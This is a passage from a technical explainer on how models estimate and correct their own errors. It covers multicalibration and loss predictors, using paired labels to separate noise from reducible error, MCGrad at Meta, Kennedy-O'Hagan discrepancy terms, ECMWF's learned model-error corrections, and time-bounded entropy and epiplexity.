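The theorem covers every bounded proper loss, meaning one whose average is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. Each loss would normally need its own loss predictor. Gollakota and colleagues show that a single model can avoid this if it is multicalibrated for a suitable collection of tests. Its own estimates of its loss are then nearly as good as those of the best loss predictor in a given class, for all proper losses that don't change too abruptly with the prediction.

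### How the equivalence held up in experiments

Gollakota and colleagues tested the relationship on two public data sets, one about credit card defaults and one about a bank's marketing campaign. They trained six kinds of base model: naive Bayes, support vector machines, random forests, logistic regression, decision trees and a neural network with three hidden layers. For each base model they trained four kinds of loss predictor: decision trees, boosted trees (XGBoost), support vector regression and another three-layer network. Every loss predictor received both the input and the base model's prediction.

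Each base model's multicalibration error was its largest smoothed calibration error on any of several groups of people, defined by features such as occupation, education and gender. The credit data had 13 groups and the bank data had 15. Every kind of loss predictor had a larger advantage when the base model's multicalibration error was larger.

The pattern also appeared within single models. For the decision tree, the support vector machine and naive Bayes, the neural loss predictor had a larger advantage in the groups where the base model was worse calibrated. For logistic regression, random forests and the neural network, its advantage was negligible in every group. The decision tree result was contrary to the study's expectation that decision trees would be well calibrated without any adjustment.

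The experiments are narrow evidence because they used only two data sets, both tables with a modest number of columns. But they do add to the theorem, which measures calibration failure with weights built from the loss predictors themselves, because the relationship still appeared with groups that people had chosen beforehand.

### The blind spot at one half

If the model predicts 0.5, its squared loss is 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so its estimate of its own loss is always right. If the event actually happens 90% of the time, predicting 0.9 would cut the average loss by nearly two thirds, to 0.09. But no loss predictor can have an advantage when the model predicts 0.5, because the loss doesn't vary and 1 − 2p in the identity above is zero.

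Logarithmic loss has the same blind spot, so switching to it doesn't help. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several losses whose blind spots differ. For example, adding a fixed penalty of 0.2 to the squared loss whenever the event happens leaves the best prediction unchanged but moves the blind spot to 0.6. At a prediction of 0.5, the loss is then 0.45 if the event happens and 0.25 if it doesn't, so the expected loss under the model's prediction is 0.35. If the true rate is 90%, the average loss is 0.43, and the difference reveals the error. Anyone with the recorded outcomes can also look at the residuals directly, which have no blind spot.

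### Errors a model can locate

The equivalence limits how much a model's estimate of its own errors can add to what its probabilities already imply. Some networks have two outputs, one for the prediction and one for the expected loss, computed from the same internal representation. Gollakota and colleagues conclude that when such a network finishes training on classification, either the loss output hardly improves on the baseline or the prediction output is worse than it could be. The loss output may still be useful during training, for finding regions that need correcting, and in tasks such as outlining objects, where a prediction doesn't always come with a loss estimate of its own.

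A model that can locate its error in this way could therefore have removed it, for instance with the algorithm that repairs multicalibration failures. The improved predictor has to do the work of both models, so it may exceed the first model's limits on size or computation. A network with two outputs already does most of that work.

In the million-facts example, correcting the model's errors takes about as much memory as the model itself. A model with half a million bits gets at least 110,000 of the yes-or-no answers wrong. If a loss predictor identified exactly those answers, reversing them would correct every error. But listing which 110,000 of the million answers are wrong takes about 500,000 bits. Together, the model and the predictor would have the million bits needed to store all the facts.

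A model's own probabilities can also show where its errors are, even if it cannot remove them. Suppose the half-million-bit model stores the first half of the facts and assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the others. Its probabilities imply an expected loss of zero on the stored facts and 0.25 on the rest. Both estimates are correct, so no loss predictor could improve on them, but the model still cannot answer the second half of the questions.

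A loss predictor can find more errors if it has information that the first model lacked. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that screens X-rays with a model developed elsewhere. The hospital may have less computing power than the developer, but it has its patients' medical histories and its doctors' observations. With this information, a simple loss predictor could find errors that nobody could have found from the X-rays alone. The hospital could also use the information to improve the predictions.

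### Why squared loss says less about numerical outcomes

In the yes-or-no case, the average loss revealed the true rate because the rate also determines how much the outcomes vary. A numerical outcome can have any combination of average and spread, so the average loss does not reveal the true average. In the straight-line example, x − 1/6 with its estimated noise variance of 0.0156 implies the same expected loss everywhere. A good loss predictor would instead give about 0.038 at x = 0 and 0.017 at x = 0.5, correctly showing that the line does worst at the ends.

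But we can't tell from the figure of 0.038 what is wrong at x = 0. The line could be 1/6 too low, as it is, or 1/6 too high. It could also be exactly right, and the noise there could have a standard deviation of 0.194 instead of 0.1. More data or a better model would remove the error in the first two cases but not in the third.

Training the second model to predict the residual itself recovers the sign of the error, and subtracting the square of the average residual from the loss leaves the noise. The method works because the parabola barely changes between neighbouring inputs, so nearby outcomes can substitute for repeated outcomes at the same input. If the target rose and fell rapidly, the residuals near x = 0 might average zero, and the second model would treat the swings as noise.

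Gopalan and Hu point out that a large squared loss can arise either because outcomes are random or because they follow a rule too complex for the model class, and the loss alone doesn't show which. For example, a model that can't compute the distant digits of pi can give each possible digit a probability of 0.1 and estimate its own loss correctly, even though none of that loss comes from randomness.

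Collecting more cases doesn't solve the problem if each input has only one outcome. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 result by Barber that it is in general impossible to tell from such data how close a model's probabilities are to the true ones without assumptions about the true ones.

### Two outcomes for the same input

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, explain how a second outcome helps. Suppose a model gives a 50% probability that a broken bone needs a cast for every X-ray in a large set that it cannot tell apart. Every scan might be ambiguous, with doctors splitting evenly on each, or half the scans might clearly require a cast and the other half clearly not. With one doctor's opinion per scan, both situations produce half yes and half no. With two independent opinions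 per scan, the doctors disagree on half the ambiguous scans and on none of the clear ones.

If the true probability of a yes on a scan is q, two doctors disagree about it with probability 2q(1 − q), which is twice the noise. In an intermediate case where the doctors disagree about 30% of the scans, the average noise is therefore 0.15. The model's squared loss is 0.25, and the other 0.10 is error that a model could remove if it could distinguish the scans.

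Pairs of outcomes can therefore measure error that nobody can yet locate. If nothing in the input shows who belongs to the group with a true rate of 60% and who belongs to the group with 80%, no loss predictor can beat the baseline of 0.21. But two independent outcomes for the same person would differ 48% of the time in the first group and 32% in the second, or 40% overall. The noise is half of that, 0.20, so the remaining 0.01 of the loss comes from giving both groups the same prediction.

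For numerical outcomes, the noise variance is half the average squared difference between two outcomes at the same input. Biologists already repeat experiments to measure noise in this way. According to Johnson and colleagues, Lahlou and colleagues train a model to predict the squared difference. In *DEUP*, Lahlou and colleagues subtract the estimated noise from the estimated loss to estimate the reducible error. In the straight-line example, this estimate is 0.038 − 0.010 = 0.028 at x = 0. Where no noise estimate is available, they use the whole predicted loss as a pessimistic estimate of the reducible error.

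### Training a model on pairs

Johnson and colleagues build the comparison into the model by training it to predict two independent answers to the same question. The model can use the first answer when it predicts the second, which they call cheating. The first answer helps only if the model's probabilities are wrong. The amount the prediction changes after the model sees the first answer measures how far its probabilities are from the right ones.

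In the X-ray example, the model gives a yes a probability of 0.5. A yes from the first doctor leaves the probability of a yes from the second at 0.5 if all the scans are ambiguous, but raises it to 1 if they are all clear. Multiplying the original probability by the increase gives 0 for the ambiguous scans and 0.25 for the clear ones. In both cases, the product equals the average squared gap between the model's probability and the true one. Johnson and colleagues prove that this equality holds for any model whose predictions for pairs are calibrated.

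Chebyshev's inequality turns the average into a guarantee about most inputs. If the estimated squared gap is 0.0005, the model's probability is within 0.1 of the true one for at least 95% of such inputs. For yes-or-no questions, a separate set of paired outcomes provides a weaker guarantee even if the model is badly calibrated. Multiplying the two residuals in each pair and averaging the products gives the true average squared gap, because independent noise cancels out. One can then widen the model's intervals accordingly.

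Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each sorted into one of ten categories by at least 50 people. With that many labels per image, the share of people choosing a category is a good approximation of its true probability. The table compares the estimated and actual squared gaps, summed over the categories. The harder version has extra categories, which make the labels more variable, and scrambled pixels in the centre of the images, which make them difficult to learn.

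| Method | Estimated gap | Actual gap | Estimated gap, harder version | Actual gap, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| One network, assuming no noise | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, network of a type called SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's estimate stayed at 0.014 while its actual gap nearly tripled, as one would expect if its members shared most of their errors. The pair method's better estimates did not come from additional labels, because the other methods received the same two labels per image, but as separate training examples.

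In another test, a small language model learned to make true statements about the digits of pi, such as "That's an even number". For the 2,506th digit, which the model had not learned, Johnson and colleagues took the probability it gave each statement and divided it by the probability it gave the same statement after receiving that statement as a first answer. The ratio was 0.53 for the statement that the digit is even and 0.28 for the statement that its name has five letters. These ratios are close to the chances that a guess would be true, 0.5 and 0.3, since five of the ten digits are even and three (three, seven and eight) have five-letter names.

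For a calibrated model, one minus the average ratio is an upper limit on the share of statements that are false. The limit usually held in the experiment. But some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and they occasionally reached about 10,000 when the first answer was garbled. Evidently, it is hard to calibrate a model over all possible pairs of sentences.

### What more than two outcomes add

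Pairs of opinions show the average squared gap but not how the gap varies from case to case. Suppose a model again predicts 50% for a set of scans. The true rates might be 40% for half of them and 60% for the rest, so the model is slightly wrong about every scan. Or the true rate might be 50% for 96% of the scans, 0% for 2% and 100% for 2%. The average squared gap is 0.01 in both situations, and pairs of opinions would look the same. With four opinions per scan, the doctors would be unanimous about 15.5% of the scans in the first situation and 16% in the second, a difference that would take thousands of scans to detect.

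Ahdritz and colleagues call a model higher-order calibrated if it correctly predicts the whole mixture of true probabilities among the inputs it treats alike. Its estimate of the noise is then right on average over those inputs, whatever the true probabilities are. They approach this goal by using k independent labels per input. Two labels are enough to estimate the noise under squared loss, but more are needed to estimate entropy, the corresponding measure for logarithmic loss. For a yes-or-no outcome, having only k labels adds an error of at most 1/√k to the predicted mixture.

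The method can start from an ordinary model. It sorts inputs into bins with similar predictions, collects several labels for each of a sample of inputs in each bin, and uses those sets of labels as the predicted mixture for that bin. The data required can grow quickly with the number of labels per input, because ten categories give 55 possible pairs of labels, ignoring order, but 92,378 possible sets of ten.

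Ahdritz and colleagues also used CIFAR-10H, with half the images for this adjustment and half for testing. Their noise estimates became more accurate with more labels per image, and going beyond two labels clearly helped. The images with the largest share of reducible uncertainty mostly showed objects from odd angles or in tight crops. People recognised these objects easily, so a better model could too. The images with the largest share of noise were mostly blurred or ambiguous, though annotators also disagreed about a few that looked clear.

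### What counts as a repeat

Repeated outcomes are not always available. A patient's illness takes its course only once, and a second doctor's opinion repeats only the diagnosis. If all doctors make the same mistake about a type of fracture, their agreement will make the noise look small, and a model that learns from them will appear to have no error on those fractures. Repeated outcomes are easier to get when copying a large model into a smaller one, because developers can run the large model on the same input as often as they like.

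What counts as noise also depends on what is held fixed. If room temperature caused all the scatter in the straight-line example, the noise variance estimated from pairs of measurements at the same x would be 0.01 for pairs taken on different days and zero for pairs taken at the same temperature.

Johnson and colleagues use this in a simulated task where an agent has to get past a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. A model learns by imitating experts who always know where the patch is, but it receives the location only half the time. Each training pair consists of two expert routes from the same episode, so the patch is in the same place for both. When the location is hidden, one expert's route across the lake helps predict the other's, so the method marks such routes as doubtful and keeps only those that go around the lake. If the two routes had come from different episodes, the method would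 have treated the patch's position as noise and accepted routes across the lake.

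## Correcting predictions from past errors

Anyone with a record of a model's residuals can use it to improve the model's predictions. They look for a pattern in the residuals, such as predictions that are too low for one kind of input, and add a correction that removes it. Then they test the corrected model on new outcomes, not used to find the pattern. If the error falls, they keep the correction, calculate the new residuals and look again. They stop when no further correction reduces the error on new outcomes.

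This can remove approximation error, because the corrections enlarge the model class, but it can't remove noise.

### Boosting the straight line

Gradient boosting automates the procedure. In each round, a program fits a small model to the current residuals and adds its output to the predictions. (With losses other than squared error, the small model fits the direction in which changing each prediction would lower the loss fastest.)

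In the straight-line example, the first model is x − 1/6, and fitting another straight line to its residuals changes nothing. Suppose the small model can instead use one line below x = 1/2 and another above it. The best pair is 1/8 − x/2 on the left and x/2 − 3/8 on the right, which together form a V. Adding the V to the first model gives x/2 − 1/24 on the left and 3x/2 − 13/24 on the right. These are the best straight lines for the two halves, so the approximation error falls from 0.0056 to 0.00035, while the noise stays at 0.01.

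More pieces would reduce the approximation error further, but each piece has two numbers to estimate, which adds about 0.0002 to the estimation error with 100 data points. A third piece is worth having because it removes about 0.0003 of approximation error, but a fourth would remove only 0.00005, so the error on fresh outcomes is lowest with three. The error on the 100 training points keeps falling beyond three pieces because the extra pieces fit the noise in those points. With 10,000 data points, the best number of pieces is about six.

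Most boosting programs use small decision trees, which divide the inputs into regions and make a constant correction in each. A tree with a single split at x = 1/2 would correct nothing, since the residuals average zero in both halves. The best single split is near 0.15 or, by symmetry, near 0.85. Splitting at 0.15 raises the predictions to its left by 0.10 and lowers the others by 0.017, which reduces the approximation error to 0.0038. Later trees can correct the other end. Programs usually add only a fraction of each tree's correction, so that a tree fitted to noise adds little error.

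### Correcting one group at a time

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration along with an algorithm that achieves it by repeated correction. The user supplies a tolerance and a list of groups, which may overlap. The algorithm starts by giving everyone a probability of 0.5, then does the following:

1. Take a group and sort its members into bins by their current predictions, for example from 0.6 to 0.7.
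2. In each bin that is not too small, compare the average prediction with the share of members for whom the event happened.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, shift every prediction in the bin by the difference.
4. Continue through all the groups, and stop after a complete pass without a shift.

The algorithm must eventually stop, because every shift brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities. Suppose a bin holds a share m of the population and its mean residual is r. Subtracting the mean from a set of numbers lowers their average square by the square of the mean, so the correction lowers the average squared error by r² within the bin and by m × r² over the whole population. If m is 0.2 and r is 0.1, the error over the whole population falls by 0.002. When every prediction starts at 0.5, the average squared gap from the true probabilities is at most 0.25, so the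 algorithm can make at most 125 corrections of that size.

In practice, r is estimated from a sample. If the shift is off by e, the gain is m × (r² − e²), so a correction does harm when its error is larger than the residual it removes. With 100 outcomes from the bin, e is typically 0.05 or less, and the expected gain is at least 0.0015. With 25 outcomes, e can typically reach 0.1, and the expected gain may be zero.

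The limit on the number of corrections can be very large when bins are small. For example, if the tolerance is 0.1, bins are 0.1 wide and each group makes up at least a tenth of the population, the smallest bins the algorithm corrects hold a thousandth of the population. The limit is then about 130,000 corrections, though the algorithm would need that many only if nearly every correction were as small as possible.

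The algorithm needs repeated passes because groups can overlap. Suppose half the population is in group A, half is in group B, and a quarter is in both. The event has probability 0.9 for people in both groups and 0.5 for everyone else. The algorithm starts by predicting 0.5 for everyone, calculates that the event happens to 70% of group A, and raises all of A to 0.7. The predictions for people only in A were correct and are now too high. The members of B now fall into two bins. The predictions of 0.5 are correct, but the predictions of 0.7 are for people in both groups, so the algorithm raises them to 0.9. On the next pass, only the members of A outside B are still at 0.7, and the algorithm returns them to 0.5. These three corrections remove all the error, even though the overlap was not on the list of groups.

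Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had to keep their algorithm from correcting patterns that exist only in the sample. This can happen when data are reused, because the bins change after every correction and later comparisons then depend on what the sample showed earlier. Collecting new outcomes for each comparison would avoid the problem but require much more data. Instead, they limit what the algorithm learns from the sample. The algorithm submits its current average for a bin and is told only whether that average is close enough, unless it is not, in which case it also receives a slightly randomised estimate of the right figure. These replies reveal so little about individual cases that the corrections also hold for people outside the sample.

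The algorithm can also start from an existing model's predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that its corrections raise the squared error by at most a small multiple of the tolerance, and that they improve accuracy if they change the predictions a lot. Finding the groups that need correcting can be slow because each pass goes through the whole list. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, any algorithm's running time must grow as some power of the number of groups in the hardest cases.

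### How much data the corrections need

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) settled how the amount of data required depends on the error allowed. For each group, it takes the gap between prediction and event rate at each predicted value, weights it by the share of the population it affects, and adds up the results. The error, ε, is the largest total for any group. The number of cases required grows as 1/ε³, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. Ordinary calibration takes only four times as much, since a model can achieve it by predicting the overall average for everyone. Under the original guarantee for the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, converted to the same measure, the number of cases grows as 1/ε⁷, so halving the error takes 128 times as much data.

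The 1/ε³ rate applies to the hardest cases, in which the list of groups grows as the permitted error shrinks. With a fixed list, the rate is 1/ε², as for ordinary calibration. For example, ten overlapping groups divide the population into at most 1,024 non-overlapping cells, and one can estimate the average outcome in each. But the number of cells can double with each additional group, so this is practical only for short lists.

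The methods that first reached the 1/ε³ rate produced randomised predictors, which may give two identical people different probabilities. Making the random choices once and keeping them can destroy the calibration. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common inputs, where the event never happens for the first and always happens for the second. The predictor gives the first input a probability of 1/3 two thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, with these frequencies swapped for the second. The event then happens in exactly a third of the cases where the prediction is 1/3. If the predictor instead fixes one of these two values for each input, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

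Noarov and Roth avoid this by estimating the outcome rate for each input that appears often in the data and allowing only predictions close to that estimate. Rare inputs keep a wide range of possible predictions, but fixing the prediction for any one of them has little effect on the total. The resulting predictor always gives the same answer to the same input and needs about 1/ε³ cases. The best earlier guarantee for such predictors was about 1/ε⁶.

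### Corrections on hundreds of models at Meta

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues requires a list of groups, and engineers often don't know which groups to list. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes MCGrad, a method Meta uses to find them automatically. MCGrad gives a boosting program the original model's prediction and the features of each case. The program's trees can then find regions where the predictions are too high or too low, such as "users under 30 in one country with a prediction above 0.8". Correcting these predictions can create new errors because the bins change, so MCGrad runs the boosting program again on the corrected predictions. It stops when another round would raise the logarithmic loss on held-out data. If the first round would raise that loss, MCGrad returns the original model unchanged.

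On 11 public data sets, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error of a simple model by an average of 56% over a very large collection of groups. On a short list of groups chosen in advance, it reduced the error by an average of 54%, compared with 36% for the older algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, which, unlike MCGrad, was given the list.

Results from live systems are more mixed but still mostly good. In 27 live comparisons at Meta, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard way of rescaling probabilities, on 24 models. Tax and colleagues also evaluated it on the company's other machine-learning platform in two periods.

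| Effect of MCGrad | First period (120 models) | Second period (65 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of models with a lower logarithmic loss | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| Median change in logarithmic loss | −1.4% | −0.9% |
| Median change in calibration error | −54% | −58% |
| Change in logarithmic loss that a tenth of models exceeded | +0.02% | +1.75% |
| Change in calibration error that a tenth of models exceeded | +8% | +26% |

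The typical model's calibration error fell by more than half, but its logarithmic loss fell by only about 1%. One would expect this if most of its loss came from noise or from patterns that its features don't reveal. The formula m × r² also implies that correcting small residuals lowers the squared error very little. If every prediction is off by 0.02, correcting all of them lowers it by only 0.0004.

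The evidence comes from the company that developed the method, but the live comparisons were a demanding test because the competing models already had rescaled probabilities. When Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that got worse, they found that most had mismatched training and test data, in some cases because the two came from different populations.

### Discrepancy terms in physical models

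In science and engineering, a model's parameters often have a meaning of their own, such as the efficiency of a machine. Correcting such a model raises the question of how much of the error comes from a wrong parameter value and how much from a wrong equation. Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed the standard treatment in *Bayesian calibration of computer models* (2001):

outcome = model prediction + discrepancy + noise

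The discrepancy is an unknown function of the input. Kennedy and O'Hagan give it a Gaussian process prior, usually centred on zero, which makes smooth functions more probable than jagged ones. They then use the data to update the parameters and the discrepancy together.

Suppose a machine turns an effort of x into x − 0.2x² units of work. Its efficiency without friction is 1, and friction takes away 0.2x². An engineer's model leaves out friction and predicts bx, where b is the unknown efficiency. If the engineer observes efforts spread evenly between 0 and 1 and fits b without a discrepancy term, the best fit is b = 0.85, and more data make the engineer more certain of this wrong value.

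Adding a discrepancy makes the predictions between 0 and 1 accurate, but it doesn't identify the efficiency b. An efficiency of 1 with a discrepancy of −0.2x² gives the same outputs as an efficiency of 0.85 with a discrepancy of 0.15x − 0.2x². No measurement of outputs can distinguish the two, so the estimate of b depends on the prior. An engineer who knows that friction is negligible at very small efforts can require the discrepancy and its slope to be zero at x = 0. This rules out the second combination and leaves b = 1.

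Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan reached the same conclusion with a simple example in *Learning about physical parameters* (2014). Leaving out the discrepancy gave biased and overconfident estimates. Including it gave correct predictions within the range of the data. However, they recovered the true parameter values only with realistic prior knowledge of the discrepancy. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, describe the method as unstable for estimating parameters but more robust for predicting outcomes.

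Statisticians have also looked for ways to make the parameter unique without such knowledge. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) describes a method by Plumlee that allows only discrepancies orthogonal to the effect of changing the parameter, meaning that the discrepancy multiplied by that effect averages to zero. In the machine example, changing b changes the prediction in proportion to x, so the method selects b = 0.85. This value is unique, but it is the slope of the best-fitting line, not the machine's efficiency.

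Prior knowledge matters even more for predictions outside the range of the data. At an effort of 2, the machine produces 1.2 units of work. A discrepancy with a prior centred on zero returns towards zero far from the data, so the prediction drifts back to that of the uncorrected model, which is 1.7 if b is 0.85. If b has its true value of 1, the prediction drifts to 2, even further from the truth. The method would report wide uncertainty there, but the width would come mostly from the prior. An engineer who knows that friction grows with the square of the effort can estimate both b and the friction coefficient from efforts between 0 and 1 and predict the 1.2 units.

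### How weather forecasters learn model error

Weather forecasters have an unusually good record of past errors because new observations arrive continuously. A physical weather model calculates the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. At regular intervals, the forecasting centre combines its latest short forecast with new observations to produce an analysis, its best estimate of the actual state. The analysis increment is the adjustment from the forecast to the analysis, and is a kind of residual. If the increments over a region warm the forecast by an average of 0.2 degrees every 12 hours, the model is probably cooling the air there too quickly, although increments also reflect errors in the forecast's starting state and in the observations.

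Since June 2020, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has estimated part of its model's error in this way when producing each operational analysis. In *Batched NN 4D-Var*, Farchi, Chrust and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network whose correction also depends on the current weather. The network has about 1.2 million parameters. It takes the temperature, pressure and wind variables in a vertical column of the atmosphere, plus the place, date and time, and produces a correction for that column. The forecasting system updates the corrections every three hours of forecast time, which increases computation by less than 3%.

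The network first learned to predict increments from earlier years. In *Development of an offline and online hybrid model* (2024), a network trained this way had predicted 10% to 25% of the increments, depending on the variable. The effect on forecasts was much smaller. In 183 forecasts from 2025, a year outside the training data, the correction reduced errors by up to about 4% compared with the uncorrected model. The benefit was greatest after one or two days and then gradually disappeared.

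Farchi and colleagues attribute the small benefit mainly to the training's assumption that forecast error grows at a constant rate, which it usually doesn't. An increment measures the error built up over 12 hours, but the forecast needs a correction at each small time step, so the increment is divided evenly between the steps. The remedy is to run the physical model and the network together during training and adjust the network until the combined forecasts fit the observations.

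They did this for ten months of 2024 in date order, using 48-hour periods. In forecasts made during the training, errors in the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather, fell by more than 10% for up to three days ahead. But the training used observations from after each forecast began, which a real forecast couldn't do. On the 2025 forecasts, the network got worse the longer it had trained, probably because model error varies with the season and the weather pattern, and training in date order keeps adapting the network to the most recent conditions.

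Changing the training order solved this problem. Farchi and colleagues selected 48-hour periods from 2024 at random, calculated an adjustment for each of eight periods, and applied the average. Errors specific to one week or season largely cancelled out, and the 2025 forecasts improved as training continued. The corrected forecasts also contained as much wind energy as the uncorrected ones. This check is important because a model can lower its average error by blurring its forecasts, which makes storms too weak.

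The correction made forecasts worse in the tropics, so the researchers switched it off between 30 degrees north and 30 degrees south, which is half of the Earth's surface. They suspect the network needs information about humidity and about neighbouring columns. They tested the method on a coarser grid than the operational system uses, and describe it as a candidate for future operational use. ECMWF has run a fully learned forecasting model operationally since 2025. Learned models now match or surpass the best physical ones on many large-scale measures, so correcting a physical model is no longer the only way to learn from its errors.

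### What corrections cost and how they fail

Every correction makes the model larger. On a public data set about income, MCGrad started from a logistic regression with ten features, which stores 11 numbers. It ran for 35 rounds, so at the default of 94 trees per round, the corrections could contain 3,290 trees. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the size of their corrected predictor need not depend on the number of groups on the list, but their upper limit on that size grows 16-fold when the tolerance halves. When errors have no pattern, as in the million-facts example, correcting them amounts to storing the missing answers one by one. The error then falls on the cases used for the correction and stays the same on new ones.

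A method also finds only the patterns that its corrections can express. Suppose groups A and B each contain half the population, and half of each group also belongs to the other. The event has a probability of 0.6 for people in exactly one of the groups and 0.4 for people in both or neither. A model that predicts 0.5 for everyone is right on average within A and within B, so the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues makes no corrections, although every prediction is off by 0.1. Adding a third group, made up of the people in both A and B, would let the algorithm detect the error.

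A model can therefore still have approximation error when its residuals average zero in every listed group. One test is to train a different kind of model on the residuals and check whether it predicts new ones. Where repeated outcomes are available, the pairs described earlier can reveal that the error exists, but not where it is. In this example, they would put the noise at 0.24, below the model's squared loss of 0.25.

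Corrections can also become outdated. Suppose a group's mean residual was r when someone corrected it, and would now be s without the correction. The correction still helps if s is more than half of r, and does harm if s is less than half. In the earlier example, a fifth of the population had a mean residual of 0.1. If a later improvement to the underlying model removed that error, the correction would add 0.002 to the squared error instead of subtracting it, and the group's observed residuals would average −0.1.

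Randomly held-out cases do not reveal this problem because they come from the same period as the training data. MCGrad uses such cases to set its number of rounds, and Tax and colleagues warn that this may not protect a model when conditions change. A test on a later period, such as the test of ECMWF's network on 2025 forecasts, is more informative. Forecasting centres also change the conditions whenever they upgrade the physical model. Farchi and colleagues expect most upgrades to change the physical model's errors gradually, so that a short period of further training would be enough to update the correction.

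## Reducing error with more computation instead of a larger model

All the corrections in the previous section make a model larger. A model can also remove some errors without adding parameters, by computing for longer before it answers. But no amount of computation can supply a random fact that the model never stored.

### Missing information and missing computation

A table of the products of every pair of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 has a million entries. The largest is 1,000,000, so each entry takes up to 20 bits and the whole table takes about 20 million bits. A program of a few lines can compute every entry without error, but it needs about nine single-digit multiplications and a few additions to multiply a pair of three-digit numbers.

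The million-facts example is different because its answers were set by coin tosses. The counting argument holds for any running time, so at least 11% of the model's answers would be wrong even if it computed for a year.

An error comes from missing information if the model's parameters and the input don't determine the right answer, and from missing computation if they do but the model stops before working it out. It can be hard to tell from a wrong answer which was missing. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared language models' immediate answers with the answers they gave after writing out their reasoning, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts.

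| Model and test | Correct, no reasoning | Correct, with reasoning | Hallucinated, no reasoning | Hallucinated, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SimpleQA | 20.1% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA | 15.0% | 22.1% | 82.4% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 12.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 48.1% |
| GPT-5, FRAMES | 14.6% | 64.9% | 10.4% | 15.4% |

Reasoning can't have put new facts into GPT-5, so most of its additional correct answers probably came from information already in its parameters that it failed to use when it answered directly. The gain was largest on FRAMES, where there is more to work out. But even with reasoning, GPT-5 gave no correct answer to 59% of the SimpleQA questions, and many of the facts needed to answer them may not be in its parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave both more correct answers and more hallucinated ones, which suggests that reasoning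 made it attempt more questions, including ones it could not answer.

### Random to an observer with limited time

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string. Suppose the seed has 256 bits and the string has a million. Someone with unlimited time could run the generator on all 2^256 seeds, find the one that matches the first few hundred bits, and predict the rest exactly. Cryptographers require that nobody can do this in a realistic amount of computing time. Formally, no program whose running time is at most a fixed power of the seed's length can distinguish the output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage.

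Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define two measures of information that depend on the observer's computing time. Consider every program that assigns probabilities to the possible data and runs within a time limit T. Choose the one that minimises

length of the program in bits + average of log₂(1/probability it gives to the data).

The second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the program. For the chosen program, Finzi and colleagues call the first term the epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity") and the second the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures how much structure the observer can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures how much still looks random to the observer.

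A string of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign all strings equal probability. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 is low in both. Data has high epiplexity only if predicting it well within the time limit requires a long program.

For a pseudorandom generator with n bits of output, Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy exceeds n − 2 − nε for polynomial-time observers, where ε is their negligible advantage in distinguishing the output from coin tosses. Shannon's entropy, which assumes unlimited time, is at most the length of the seed. In the example, 256 bits of uncertainty would look like almost a million to these observers. The epiplexity stays close to a constant, so there is practically nothing to learn. This is because a fast program that predicted the output well could compress it, and checking whether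 a string compresses would distinguish it from coin tosses.

The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

Suppose that such a generator, rather than a coin, had produced the answers in the million-facts example. A model with half a million bits could store the generator and the seed and make no errors, given enough computation for each answer. Its class would contain the target, so the approximation error would be zero. But no feasible training could find the seed from examples. The trained model would still make about as many errors as it does with coin tosses, and all of the excess would be optimisation error. Someone who knew the seed could remove that error by supplying its 256 bits.

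### Simple rules that are hard to predict

Finzi and colleagues tested these ideas on elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells, and each cell holds a 0 or a 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules.

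They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to take a starting row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. The starting row determines the result, so the task has no noise. For each of three rules, they measured the two kinds of information in a data set of 100 million tokens.

- Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps, the row has simply moved 48 places. The networks learned this quickly, and both measures were low.
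- With rule 30, the networks made no progress. Time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was negligible, as with a pseudorandom generator.
- Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide. The loss kept falling as the networks received more computation, and epiplexity was high.

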